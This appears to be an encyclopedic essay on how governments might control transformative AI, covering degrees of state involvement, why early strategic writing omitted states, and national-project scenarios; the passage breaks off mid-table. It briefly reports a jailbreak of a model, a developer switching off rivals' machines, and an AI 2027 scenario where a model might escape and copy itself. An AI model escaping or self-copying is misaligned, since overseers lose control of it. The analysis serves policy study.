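# Governments and militaries in strategic analysis of transformative AI

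## What does it mean for a state to control advanced AI?

Strategic analysis of transformative AI is the study of which actors and decisions will shape the long-term outcome of advanced AI, and what anyone can do about them. Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. People who do this work often write scenarios, which need to specify who controls the AI. Whether that is a company, a ministry or an army affects much of what follows, including how much the public learns and whether anyone can call a halt.

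The most capable AI models currently come mostly from companies known as frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Governments test these models, buy them and occasionally try to block them. Whether this gives a state control depends on which decisions it can make against a company's wishes.

### The vocabulary

Transformative AI is defined by its effects, while artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by its ability to do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. *High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) uses a looser test: performance at or beyond human proficiency across varied domains. A system that only did chemistry could transform society without being an AGI, and an AGI that never left the laboratory would not have transformed anything yet.

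Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* reports that the president ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", so the term in American official documents now also covers ordinary software.

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. A company can log or refuse requests that customers send to its servers, and can close their accounts, but it can't do this to a customer who runs a copy of the weights on its own machines. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists weights among the targets of well-resourced state attackers. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, considers it entirely possible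 that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies, which would give it fuller access to those models than the US government has. If he is right, a government can have a copy of a model without having any say over the company that made it.

A government could fully own an AI lab and command all its staff but still fail to control the lab's model, because the model may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. "State control" below therefore means authority over the people and assets that produce AI. Whether those people can control the AI is a technical problem that a change of owner does not solve.

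Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. A takeoff lasting years would give agencies time to hire staff and legislatures time to pass laws, but one lasting weeks would leave a government that heard about it late with almost no time to act. Evidence about the pace is partial. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, and its researchers credited much of the gain to help from AI itself, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This estimate covers one company and one kind of task, so it is evidence of acceleration but doesn't show how long a takeoff would last.

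A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. The holder need not be a state. Inc. Russia, citing The Information, describes a talk in which OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman set out three ways that control over advanced AI might develop. In one, a single developer grows so strong through self-improving AI that it stops supplying computing power to everyone else and, in the extreme case, switches off its rivals' machines. Altman apparently included this scenario for completeness, but it shows why a government might not see a leading lab as just another firm.

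### Five degrees of state involvement

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* breaks "nationalisation" into custody of a system, authority over its release, access to it, and the final decision about its use. It predicts that Washington will move from visibility to conditional permission and then to operational integration, with seizure as a last resort. Access is worth treating separately, since a government can use a model without having any power over it. That gives five degrees of state involvement: visibility, access, permission, operational integration and ownership.

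Visibility means that the state knows what a lab is doing, through reports, tests or notices of accidents. In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of frontier models to report serious incidents, but the duty has gaps. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Institute for Law & AI) records that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, possibly in part because the scope of the duty is unclear. In the United States, President Trump's new AI task force has told labs to report incidents, according to Stan's October article *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026), but it has no statutory authority, as Stan noted earlier that month in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

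After a meeting with the task force on 3 December, companies that signed a White House accord agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a board committee on compliance to meet by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These steps would make the labs easier to inspect but would not let officials stop a model.

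Access means that the state can use the models, perhaps before anyone else. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that lets companies volunteer to give the federal government their most capable models up to 30 days before release (Washington Examiner, *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*, 2026). Under its express terms, nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance (quoted by the law firm Taft in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*). As written, the order therefore provides only access. TechTarget (2026) doubts that the scheme will stay voluntary for firms that sell to federal agencies or hope to, and an essay in The Cairo Review cites reports that several AI executives already believe officials expect early access. Companies that fear losing contracts may act as if early access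 were required.

Permission is a state's power to block a training run or a release. Requiring a test does not give the state that power. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models, to conduct mandatory tests before release. Under that proposal, the center could not block a release even if it found the model dangerous, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

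Some of the labs have asked for a firmer rule. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants AI models to pass inspections as aircraft do, with an agency able to block or withdraw those that fail, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*. WPXI reported that in an essay of 30 November 2026 he also called for blocking the training of models that reach certain capability levels without matching progress in safety. Blocking training matters because a model barred from release still exists, so its developer can use it internally and a thief can steal its weights.

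Under operational integration, the lab does part of the state's own work. The company develops classified versions of its models, puts staff in secure facilities and gives the government priority in a crisis, while the government may help it get chips and electricity. The Cairo Review reports that Anthropic has placed engineers inside the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, to assist with cyber operations. A lab can do secret work for an intelligence agency and still release consumer products without asking the state for permission. The five degrees are therefore a rough order of increasing involvement, and a state may skip some of them.

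The remaining degree of control is ownership, where the state buys or seizes the company, its assets or some of its shares. This includes nationalisation in the strict sense, but not soft nationalisation, which is a gradual increase in state control over companies that remain in private hands.

### Why ownership and control come apart

Partial public ownership of AI companies is no longer a fringe idea in Washington. In June, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that Trump had spoken warmly of making the public a partner in the companies. In July, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Altman was floating a 5 percent stake in the leading companies for US sovereign funds. A stake of that size would bring in money if the companies prospered, but without special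 voting rights it would not let the government cancel a training run, read a safety report or stop a release.

Control without ownership is just as easy to find. In June 2026 the US government imposed export restrictions over possible vulnerabilities in Fable 5, a public-access version of Anthropic's most capable model, and Anthropic temporarily closed access to it, Inc. Russia reports. The government did not own a share. (The legal powers that make such things possible have a section of their own.)

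Governments also have a reason to prefer this arrangement. The US government probably cares a great deal about AI for cyber operations and weapons development, and about what AI China might acquire, but rather little about how a lab prices its office assistant. If it can control what it cares about through contracts, reviews and export rules, buying the whole company would add little authority and bring lawsuits, compensation claims and political trouble.

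One objection is that this reasoning treats AI as a normal industry. A government seriously frightened of superintelligence would find a way around the legal and financial obstacles, and the result would be full nationalisation or something indistinguishable from it. That may well be right, but ownership and control would still be different things, because a state could have the same control as under nationalisation while the shares stayed private.

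Owning an AI lab gives a state additional control. An owner decides whatever the law and the contracts leave open, appoints the directors, and keeps those rights when a contract expires. But even full ownership may give a minister less control than expected. If nobody in the ministry can interpret the lab's test results, the ministry will depend on the managers it is supposed to command.

### Military use is a separate matter

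An army can be an ordinary customer of an AI company, buying the same model as a bank on the same terms, with no influence over what the company trains next. In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over the company's refusal to allow certain military uses, but a dispute of this kind is a sign that the customer does not yet set the terms.

Conversely, a state can control a lab for civilian reasons, such as preventing fraud, protecting hospitals from cyberattack, limiting political speech or spreading the economic gains. According to the essay in The Cairo Review, Chinese labs work under much closer state supervision than American ones. Yet the author finds no evidence that they are deeply involved in China's military industry, whereas the Pentagon and American intelligence agencies use models from US labs. The claim about China is hard to check because a secretive military would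 not disclose its suppliers. Even so, the comparison is a reason not to infer military use from the amount of state control.

Max instead distinguishes commercial AGI, which is subject to markets and regulators, from state-grade AGI, which is built for security and subject to a national command. He objects to the usual label "dual-use" because it suggests one technology with two applications, whereas he argues that the institutions that build a system also shape its design. That could become true of future systems. For now, each of his types specifies who builds a model, who governs it and what it is for, and Anthropic's work with the NSA already fits neither type, since a company builds the model and a spy agency uses it.

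### An imaginary company

Suppose a company called Alder trains a model that finds flaws in software better than any human. The model could help defenders repair hospital and power-grid systems or help attackers break into them. The table shows each degree of state involvement separately, and "ownership" in it means full ownership.

| Degree | Who may start training? | Who holds the weights? | Who approves release? | Who can refuse a use? |
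|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Alder, with a report to the state | Alder | Alder | Alder |
| Access | Alder | Alder, unless it agrees to supply a copy | Alder | Alder, through its terms of use |
| Permission | Alder, if the state consents | Alder, under any security conditions the state sets | The state | Alder; the state can also forbid uses |
| Operational integration | Alder, with state work first in a crisis | Alder, and perhaps the state for classified versions | Alder for public versions, the state for classified ones | Alder within its contracts; the state may override it in a crisis |
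| Ownership | The state | The state, through the company | The state | The state |

With visibility alone, officials might learn that the model has found a way into the power grid, and could ask Alder to delay its release. Early access would give them a few weeks to repair the grid before the public, including criminals, got the model. They could insist on a delay only if Alder needed their permission. The last column changes most slowly, because Alder can accept a lot of state control, even a licence to train, and still keep the right to refuse a particular job.

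Real cases don't fit the table neatly. Anthropic said that its model Mythos outperformed humans at some cybersecurity tasks, and released it only to selected companies and organisations that maintain critical software. The Cairo Review cites June 2026 reports that the NSA was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. In the later dispute over Fable 5, the government believed that somebody had found a jailbreak, a way round the model's safeguards. Anthropic answered that the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. Amazon's cloud business, which reportedly raised the alarm, played a role that the table has no column for. Officials, the lab and the cloud company seem to have improvised a decision together. The government thus exercised something close to a veto over one model in the same month that Trump signed an order disclaiming any licensing regime.

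### Three questions

Arguments about governments and AI often go wrong because the participants are answering different questions. One question is whether states will take control of advanced AI. The answer is a forecast and should specify the degree of control, since a requirement for government permission may be likely and government ownership unlikely. A second is whether states should take control, which depends on values as well as facts, and again on the degree. Amodei, for example, wants the government to be able to block a model, but that does not commit him to a view on whether it should own his company. A third is whether analysts should study the possibility or publicise it. Private research and a public campaign have different effects, so a person may favour one and oppose the other.

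The worry behind the last question is an attention hazard, the risk that discussing a possibility leads someone to pursue it. A closely related idea is securitisation, the process by which an issue comes to be treated as a matter of national security and so to justify exceptional measures. Max stresses that declaring a threat is not enough, because an audience has to accept the declaration. The essay in The Cairo Review similarly argues that when the heads of the labs compare AI to nuclear weapons, they strengthen the case for exceptional state power at home and persuade Beijing that an American weapons project is under way. This is a plausible conjecture about how officials interpret such language.

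Whether people expect state control, whether they want it and whether they will discuss it publicly are separate questions. The same author thinks that soft nationalisation has already begun, wants enough oversight and diplomacy to keep either government from resorting to seizure, and discusses the subject publicly while warning that the wrong analogy could help bring seizure about. Someone else might hope for public ownership but expect the companies to defeat it. A third person might be convinced that a government takeover is both coming and desirable, but publish nothing about it for fear of starting a race with China.

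## Why did much strategic writing leave governments out?

Several of the first people to write about superintelligence as a strategic problem expected states to take control of it. Nobody had refuted this view, but many later writers assumed that companies would make the important decisions, or discussed an AI system and its designers as though no government were watching.

### What the early writers expected

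Shulman and Armstrong (2011) considered how a state might launch an "AI Manhattan Project". They were concerned about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems and technical progress speeds up enormously. A country whose explosion began a few months after its rival's might find itself many generations of technology behind, and the rival might then be able to disarm it safely. States that understood this would have strong incentives to push research forward and to keep any system capable of such an explosion under government control. Shulman and Armstrong did not think that better drones would upset the balance of power in the same way, since a country that was slightly behind could still defend itself with older weapons, including nuclear ones. Companies play no part in the summary they published online, and a reader asked in a comment whether a corporate arms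 race deserved consideration too.

Two years later, Brian Tomasik predicted more bluntly in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013) that the US military would at some point confiscate the AI project from Google or Facebook, unless it was already secretly ahead of them. He admitted that the US government as a whole is slow and clumsy with computers, but he had a higher opinion of the NSA and of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. He cited the Manhattan Project and the Space Race as evidence of what the government can do when it tries.

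Tomasik allowed three exceptions. AI might improve so suddenly that nobody anticipated it, private developers might stay hidden for long enough, or they might move to a country where no state could take the project from them. He expected hiding to get harder as surveillance improved, and he suspected that other countries would not tolerate a safe haven for AI developers any more than they tolerate one for terrorists. Although he had predicted confiscation, he concluded more mildly that governments would probably control AI development in the end, or at least work closely with Google. The essay, which he revised until 2016, also quotes Sam Altman, who thought that governments would probably have more resources than any private company once they got serious.

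In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that intelligence agencies did not appear to be looking very hard for promising AI projects, presumably because hardly anyone thought superintelligence was near. If prestigious scientists came to believe it was just around the corner, he wrote, the agencies would probably start to monitor the people involved, and any project that made enough progress "could then be promptly nationalized". He did not predict that a state would do this. Bostrom thought it would be fairly easy to track the leading project, because an agency would need to watch only a few well-funded groups. He thought preventing all AI work would be much harder, because he believed the research required only a personal computer. That belief is now outdated, because the leading models depend on large clusters of chips, which are easier to watch than people working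 on personal computers.

Carrigan, in *Nick Bostrom's curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*, quotes this passage and calls it politically naive, not least because Bostrom seems to assume that technology firms are not already tied to the national security establishment. If Carrigan is right, the state may never step in at a single moment, and a writer who waits for one will overlook the state's existing involvement.

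### How the state dropped out

Chalmers (2010), a philosophical analysis of the intelligence explosion, is an early example of careful writing that gives governments little attention. David Chalmers asks how "we" should design AI to improve the chances of a good outcome. He divides the possible constraints into internal ones, which concern a system's abilities and values, and external ones, which concern its relations with people, such as keeping it away from the physical world until somebody has checked that it is safe. He notes that commercial, intellectual or military competition might lead people to ignore such constraints, but says that he will largely set aside the practical question of how anyone would impose them. He mentions governments briefly as bodies that might try to prevent AI by law or force, and again in a footnote. This is a sensible division of labour for a philosopher,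 but it causes problems when someone plans for the real world with the same "we", because it assumes a designer who answers to no state.

Other writers put a company in the designer's place. In *AI researchers don't understand the state*, testdrivenzen says it is an extremely common mistake to model the future as a game between AI companies, with governments in the background. For instance, researchers join the company they regard as the good guys, to help it win the race or to have influence when it matters. But even if that company built a safe superintelligence, a competitor might release a dangerous one a month later. The plan therefore implicitly requires the winner to perform a "pivotal act", something that stops everyone else on Earth from building AI irresponsibly. To do that, the company would need to gain control of every government, and it is hard to see why governments would let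 it.

The argument is strong against anyone who expects one company to end the race alone. It is weaker against a researcher who joins a lab to improve its safety tests, or who hopes a careful company will show governments what rules to write.

Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, had noticed the same gap. In *Governments will take control of AGI before it's ASI, right?*, a short post from 2024, he said he had been puzzled that analyses of AGI policy so seldom included government control and military applications. ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence.)

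Hardly anyone who leaves governments out explains why. A few writers have given reasons for their own silence or priorities, but other explanations come from critics guessing what their colleagues believe. Herd's account of his own motives is good evidence of those motives, even if his reasoning is flawed. The critics' guesses are weaker evidence, because a critic may attribute to other people an argument that none of them ever held.

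### Keeping quiet on purpose

Herd's own explanation was concern about an attention hazard. He wrote that he had not wanted to speak up "just in case we're all keeping mum so as not to ...". After Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast a government-run AI project in *Situational Awareness* (2024), Herd thought the secret was out and changed his mind.

Herd guessed that other people might be keeping quiet, and joined in. He does not report that anyone had agreed to do so. If several people reasoned as he did, a whole field could avoid a subject even though none of its members knew of a good reason to.

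The worry was at least a decade old. A friend had warned Tomasik that if the idea of AI arms races became widely known, governments might take it more seriously and start racing earlier, leaving less time to make AI safe. Tomasik connected this warning with Chalmers's footnote about a discussion with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point. They discussed whether the military or another part of the government might try to prevent human-level AI, or the more intelligent systems Chalmers calls AI+. The consensus was that it would not, because prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power got there first. Chalmers added that one might expect an arms race once people registered what an intelligence explosion could do. He noted that, by the same reasoning, Chinese AI+ would seem far riskier to the US government than its own.

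The conversation was informal, and no participant is known to have been in charge of policy. It somewhat supports Tomasik's friend, since officers who thought about an intelligence explosion concluded that their country should not hold back. But it also suggests that silence about arms races would have achieved little. The officers needed only the idea of an intelligence explosion and the knowledge that America has rivals. To keep them from reaching that conclusion, researchers would have had to stop talking about superintelligence altogether, including its dangers.

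Tomasik took the warning seriously enough to invoke the unilateralist's curse. If each of several people can publish a dangerous idea, the most optimistic of them will let it out even if all the others judge that it should stay private, so each ought to be more reluctant than their own judgement suggests. He even considered promoting international cooperation on other grounds, without mentioning AI arms races. In the end his gut feeling was that talking about them was not too risky, for five reasons:

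- Super-powerful AI is hard to keep secret when it already appears in popular films.
- Governments cannot develop ways to verify or restrict a technology without knowing what it is.
- If they think about the issue decades in advance, they are more likely to cooperate and less likely to panic.
- Most people who analyse military arms races do not seem worried about discussing them in public.
- A concrete account of an arms race makes a better case for global cooperation than a general wish for harmony.

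Tomasik saw a weakness in his appeal to other analysts, because those who think public discussion is dangerous would stay quiet and he would hear mainly from those who do not. The point about early warning has weakened the most since 2013. It relied on the assumptions that strong AI was decades away and that most research was public, so a country would lose little by waiting for negotiations. Neither assumption is safe for frontier labs in 2026. The point about verification does not depend on the date, because inspectors always need to know what they are looking for.

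When Tomasik posted the essay on LessWrong, an online forum, a reader pointed out that a forum post is not a campaign aimed at government officials. The hazard does depend on the audience, but it also depends on whether government attention would be bad, and Tomasik was unsure about that. A race between two governments might be easier to stop than what he called a Wild West race among a dozen private developers, and governments that recognised the problem might be able to impose a moratorium on private work.

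The attention hazard is no longer a good reason to leave governments out altogether. The White House now has a task force named after superintelligence, and The Cairo Review notes that a recent draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures". Officials are already considering the possibility, so writing about it would not alert them to it. Publishing some details may still be hazardous, such as a practical plan for seizing a lab's weights before its staff could react. Herd has since come to see publicity as a possible tool. He argues that explaining why governments should control AGI may be one of the few tools available to people who already worry about it, and that they should work out whether they want to use it.

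### Forecasts that help to fulfil themselves

Even officials who know the subject well may act differently if a forecast persuades them that rivals are already racing or that a military takeover of AI is inevitable.

In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) assessed the risks of both the race narrative and an actual race. These included an incentive to cut corners on safety and governance and a greater chance of conflict. They also looked for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration. But they thought the narrative had some basis in fact, since industry research groups were competing for a limited pool of talented people and China had announced ambitious goals for leadership in AI.

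Gideon Futerman went further in his criticism of Aschenbrenner. He held that issues ultimately become security matters because people construct them as such through what they say. A reader answered that military and economic incentives might be at least as influential as rhetoric. That seems right for AI, because a model that can break into foreign networks would interest an intelligence agency even if nobody had written about a race. Futerman still wrote about the subject. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Katzke and Futerman start from the racers' own assumptions, including that states are rational and put survival first, and argue that an American race to superintelligence would be extremely dangerous.

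Leicht's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* (2025) makes the argument most fully. It responds to *Superintelligence Strategy*, in which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that great powers deter one another from building destabilising AI by threatening sabotage. Leicht thought that *Superintelligence Strategy*, like Aschenbrenner's earlier work, assumed against the evidence that national security agencies would soon play a leading role in AI. The Pentagon's AI contracts were a tiny part of its budget, and it showed no sign of hiring leading researchers or buying chips on a massive scale. When President Trump presented Stargate, a plan for $500 billion of private investment in computing for OpenAI, he spoke almost entirely about civilian benefits and risks.

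Leicht also saw obstacles to a bigger state role. Private investors were paying for American AI progress and might stop if the government took charge. Current models seemed worth more to businesses than to armies, which need much higher reliability. The technology wing of Trump's coalition wanted the government to spend less and leave the industry alone.

Leicht allows that the many people who predicted the opposite may have been right, but he also lists what they stood to gain. A leading lab with close government ties is harder for a newcomer to displace. A defence contractor benefits if everyone expects a rush of military spending. Safety advocates may find that Republicans who would never regulate a commercial product will accept rules for a strategic one. Other organisations then see influential people talking about security and rewrite their proposals to match, until money and policy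 have shifted enough to make the prediction true.

Much of Leicht's evidence was out of date by mid-2026, after the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic, the NSA's reported use of Mythos and the restrictions on Fable 5. His argument about political and financial obstacles has held up better, since the state became more involved without buying the labs or paying for their training runs.

These events do not settle whether the forecasters were simply right or helped bring about what they predicted. The reported jailbreak behind the Fable 5 restrictions was not caused by essays about superpowers. But Anthropic had said that Mythos was too dangerous for general release, and the Cairo Review essay argues that a lab that does this has already conceded the central premise behind state control. Yet if the model can find software flaws at scale, Anthropic was telling the owners of vulnerable systems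 something they needed to know. The argument that predictions fulfil themselves is stronger against claims that a takeover is inevitable than against plain reports of what a model can do.

Fear of securitisation is a poor reason for leaving governments out, because doing so leaves the subject to people who want securitisation. An analyst with this fear can instead say under what conditions securitisation would happen, who would gain and how to resist it, as Leicht does.

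### No time, or no attention

One of Tomasik's exceptions, a sudden leap, gives a different reason to ignore governments. If takeoff lasted only days, whoever was running the system would make the decisions, and they would probably work for a company. Shulman and Armstrong imagined that a lead of a few months could leave one country helpless against another. Such a lead could also leave a government helpless against a firm on its own territory.

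Herd thinks that people who work on alignment inherited from those years a picture of humanity as inattentive, and did not revise it when they began to expect a slower takeoff. He is describing other people's thinking, but his account fits Bostrom's remark about intelligence agencies that were not looking. Herd argues that even a few years of visible progress would give states enough warning. He thinks politicians may well miss the implications until it is too late, but he does not believe that everyone in national security would. Officials would not have to nationalise anything, he argues, because "a couple of guys with guns" could turn up at the company and explain that the government wants a say in all consequential decisions.

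Military writers had noticed superintelligence before the current boom. *Singularity Race* (Hopkins 2022), a US Army major's thesis at the Command and General Staff College, treats it as a military revolution. In 2023 a Marine Corps University journal published *The Singleton Paradox*, which considers an AI that takes over central decision-making for entire societies, and a possible war between those who have one and those trying to build one. A thesis and a journal article prove only that officers could study the subject, and are little evidence of what commanders believed. The government's dealings with Anthropic in 2026 are much stronger evidence of official attention, and it is now wrong to describe Washington as inattentive.

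But an official may follow AI closely and still miss a leap inside a particular lab. The Cairo Review lists four events that could push Washington towards tighter control, and one is a major training run or jump in capability that regulators hear about too late or cannot evaluate themselves. Older writers instead expected a surprise to keep the state out. Which view is right depends on whether officials can still act when they find out.

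Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that a private company is less likely than a government project to become a de facto world government, because the company's own state starts with far more hard power, can monitor the company, and can take control by force or threat once the company is clearly becoming extremely powerful. But it accepts that nobody can yet rule out a very fast and concentrated intelligence explosion. In that case, the state might no longer be stronger than the company by the time the danger was clear.

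Some people doubt that the state would prevail even in a slower takeoff. A reader of Herd's post suggested that politicians depend on voters who spend much of their time online, where technology companies can bury good news about one candidate and promote it about another. The reader added that the government would have to prepare a takeover in secret while using phones and messaging services that the companies own. Herd answered that this might apply to Google and Meta but not to OpenAI or Anthropic, which do not control media. He also thought existing security law would probably be enough, so the parties would not need a secret deal, and said he had relied on GPT-4o for legal advice on this point.

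A commenter on another post, *The US government may find it difficult to seize control*, offered a simpler reply. Officials who wanted the power of a superintelligence would go after the people who run it rather than the system itself. This would work only while those people could still command it.

### If nobody controls the system

Changing who owns an AI system does not fix misalignment, so people who consider misalignment the main danger have a reason to work on the technical problem and leave the question of ownership to others.

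Some of the writers who gave states a large role accepted part of this reasoning. Herd says the biggest variable is whether AGI stays under human control, and that policy is more or less irrelevant if it does not. Tomasik predicted confiscation but still suspected that technical research of the kind done at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was worth more than promoting international cooperation. Shulman and Armstrong gave special moral weight to an AI accident because it could end the human species, though they also warned that a national monopoly might lead to permanent totalitarianism. They all treated this reasoning as grounds for ranking one problem above another, but they still wrote about states.

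The argument weakens when someone goes from "equally dangerous once built" to "equally likely to be built". Shulman and Armstrong explain why the circumstances of development affect that likelihood. With more computing power, AI systems can run faster or in many more copies, which speeds up progress but leaves people unable to supervise them in detail. Systems that have to make decisions at such speed also need very general methods, which makes their behaviour harder to predict. A developer in a close race may accept this danger, and those with the most optimistic or cavalier view of the risk are more likely to take the lead. This doesn't show that governments would be more reckless than companies. But anyone estimating the chance of misalignment has to assume something about who is racing whom, and a writer who leaves states out assumes that they won't change that chance.

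If the technical problem is solved, it matters even more who controls the system. Herd expects AGI to follow instructions for at least a while, and a government in control would then decide how to use it militarily and economically. The argument for ignoring governments therefore holds fully only for someone who thinks misalignment is nearly certain whoever builds the system.

### Governments are hard to model

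Some writers probably left governments out because a scenario with three rival companies is easier to write and to read. Chalmers said he was setting practical questions aside, and others may have wanted to make one point about AI without first explaining how Congress works. There is a lot to explain. *Soft Nationalization* (Cheng and Katzke, 2024) divides the tools that the US government might use on AI labs into thirteen sets, each ranging from mild to severe. Even if each set were only on or off, there would be 8,192 possible combinations, without accounting for timing or China's actions.

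Lack of expertise may also have led writers to leave governments out. Herd says that he is no expert in government or law. Secrecy makes the problem worse, because outsiders can't tell whether the Pentagon has no plan or just no public one. Leicht concedes that the public evidence he relied on was compatible with securitisation happening out of public view. He adds that once AI becomes a security matter, a government can dismiss outside experts by saying they don't know what its secret systems can do.

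Researchers may also have felt that they had more influence over a lab where their friends worked than over a defence ministry. This explanation comes from critics such as testdrivenzen, who describes people joining a company to be on the inside. Herd does not know whether he would rather have Altman or the US government in charge of AGI, and doubts that he gets a choice. But he thinks the attitudes of officials and the public may be critical, and that people can work on those attitudes in advance.

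Another mistake, with no hidden motive behind it, may explain much of the omission. A writer who asks only whether the government will seize the labs, and decides that it won't, may write only about companies and overlook lesser forms of control such as permits, contracts and quiet pressure. Herd had heard people dismiss government involvement because a Manhattan Project or nationalisation seemed unlikely. He agreed that both were unlikely, but thought it didn't follow that the companies would be left alone. Cheng and Katzke also expect state control to grow, though they regard full nationalisation as a last resort.

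Leaving governments out for simplicity is still reasonable in some kinds of work, such as testing whether a model conceals its abilities. But a forecast of when the public will get the next model should consider how the president might act, because the government has already kept one model from its users.

### Does the charge of neglect still hold?

Cheng and Katzke wrote in 2024 that they had yet to see anyone describe a realistic model of the US government's coming role in controlling frontier AI. The claim depends largely on the word "realistic", because they knew of Aschenbrenner's forecast and other accounts of nationalisation, which they considered a narrow subset of what might happen. Their own model starts from the observations that private American labs lead the field, that advanced AI will affect national security, and that the US government prioritises staying ahead of its rivals.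 They infer that the government will tighten its control step by step. They say explicitly that they are describing this behaviour, not recommending it.

Herd thought they had made his argument in more detail but still overestimated how hard the labs would be to control and underestimated how readily governments change or ignore laws in an emergency. In 2025 he still called the methods and motives for government control underexplored. He had talked to many people in alignment who were certain that the government would not intervene in time to matter, and to others who were just as certain that it would. This confident disagreement, with little research behind either side, is better evidence that the subject is neglected than the number of articles about it.

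Some strategic writers did consider states. Rivalry between states had been a theme since Shulman and Armstrong, and in *AI Nationalism* (2018), Hogarth asked how progress in machine learning could create instability among nation states. Political scientists have also joined the discussion. Contributors to RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, include the international relations scholar James Fearon.

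These works mostly leave open which official in a government would hear about a dangerous model, whether that person could understand the evidence, and who could then give an order that a company had to obey. In the dispute over Fable 5, The Cairo Review could not identify who had the authority to delay or restrict a frontier model, and thought that several agencies had probably been involved. The charge of neglect is still partly fair on this point, although the officials themselves may not know how these decisions would be made either.

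testdrivenzen's complaint would survive even a large literature on states, because it concerns what people do as well as what they write. A researcher may have read every forecast of government control and still choose an employer on the assumption that the company will be free to keep its promises.

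## What do scenarios of a national AI project assume?

Forecasters who include governments often imagine a national project, a single state-led effort to build AGI or superintelligence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, described one in *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. A commission that advises Congress then recommended that the United States start such a project. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, also formerly at OpenAI, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a fictional account that follows the American and Chinese governments almost month by month. The three differ in how much they expect or want the state to take over, but they rely on similar assumptions. By late 2026 there was some evidence about most of these assumptions.

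### Aschenbrenner's "Project"

In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the United States will have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expects it to start the way the American response to Covid did. In late February 2020 hardly anyone took the virus seriously, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10 percent of GDP.

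In his account, pressure for a national project builds in stages. By 2025 or 2026, AI earns the big technology companies over $100 billion a year and beats people with doctorates at raw problem-solving. By 2027 or 2028, AI agents start to automate software engineering and other office jobs. At some point there is a frightening demonstration, perhaps of a model that helps novices make biological weapons or hacks critical systems by itself. China has probably launched its own large effort, and the discovery of its spies in American labs may cause an uproar. Around late 2026 or 2027, people in the Pentagon and Congress ask whether the United States needs a Manhattan Project for AGI, and soon decide that it does.

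Aschenbrenner expects the government to work with AI labs much as the Pentagon works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He doesn't expect the military to employ the researchers, although he doesn't rule it out. In his scenario, cloud providers, AI labs and the government form a joint venture, perhaps through defence contracts, and the leading labs "voluntarily" merge (his quotation marks). A core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure site. Congress provides trillions of dollars for chips and power, and the project builds a trillion-dollar computing cluster. The government controls the chain of command, security and all military uses.

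Aschenbrenner expects AI companies to keep the civilian business once the most dangerous period is over, much as Boeing built long-range bombers with the military and then used the technology for the 707 airliner. He notes that even this would give private companies an unusually large role in something comparable to a weapon of mass destruction, since companies may make parts for nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one.

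He says that his main claim is a prediction, although much of the chapter argues that a government project is also the only sane option. He bases this prediction largely on the view that it would be absurd for officials not to act. He thinks no government would let a start-up's chief executive command the most powerful weapon in the world. This is a good reason to expect officials to want control, but they might settle for a veto over the models that worry them instead of merging the labs.

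### The two governments in *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, the leading American lab is a fictional company called OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival is DeepCent. The Chinese government acts first. By mid-2026 China has about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power, and DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. Hawks in the Communist Party persuade the General Secretary that China can no longer ignore the race, and he begins to nationalise Chinese AI research.

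At first the companies only share information. Over the next year the best researchers join a collective led by DeepCent, and the state directs over 80 percent of new AI chips to a secure site at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. But Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in their notes that about half of China's AI computing initially stays outside the collective, much of it running ordinary services such as recommendation algorithms.

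The American government gets involved more gradually, and mostly through a contract.

| Date in the scenario | What prompts the change | What the state gains |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | AI agents become commercially useful | More Pentagon contracts with OpenBrain for cyber operations, data analysis and research |
| January 2027 | Tests show that a new model, Agent-2, might be able to escape and copy itself | A few dozen officials know what the unreleased model can do |
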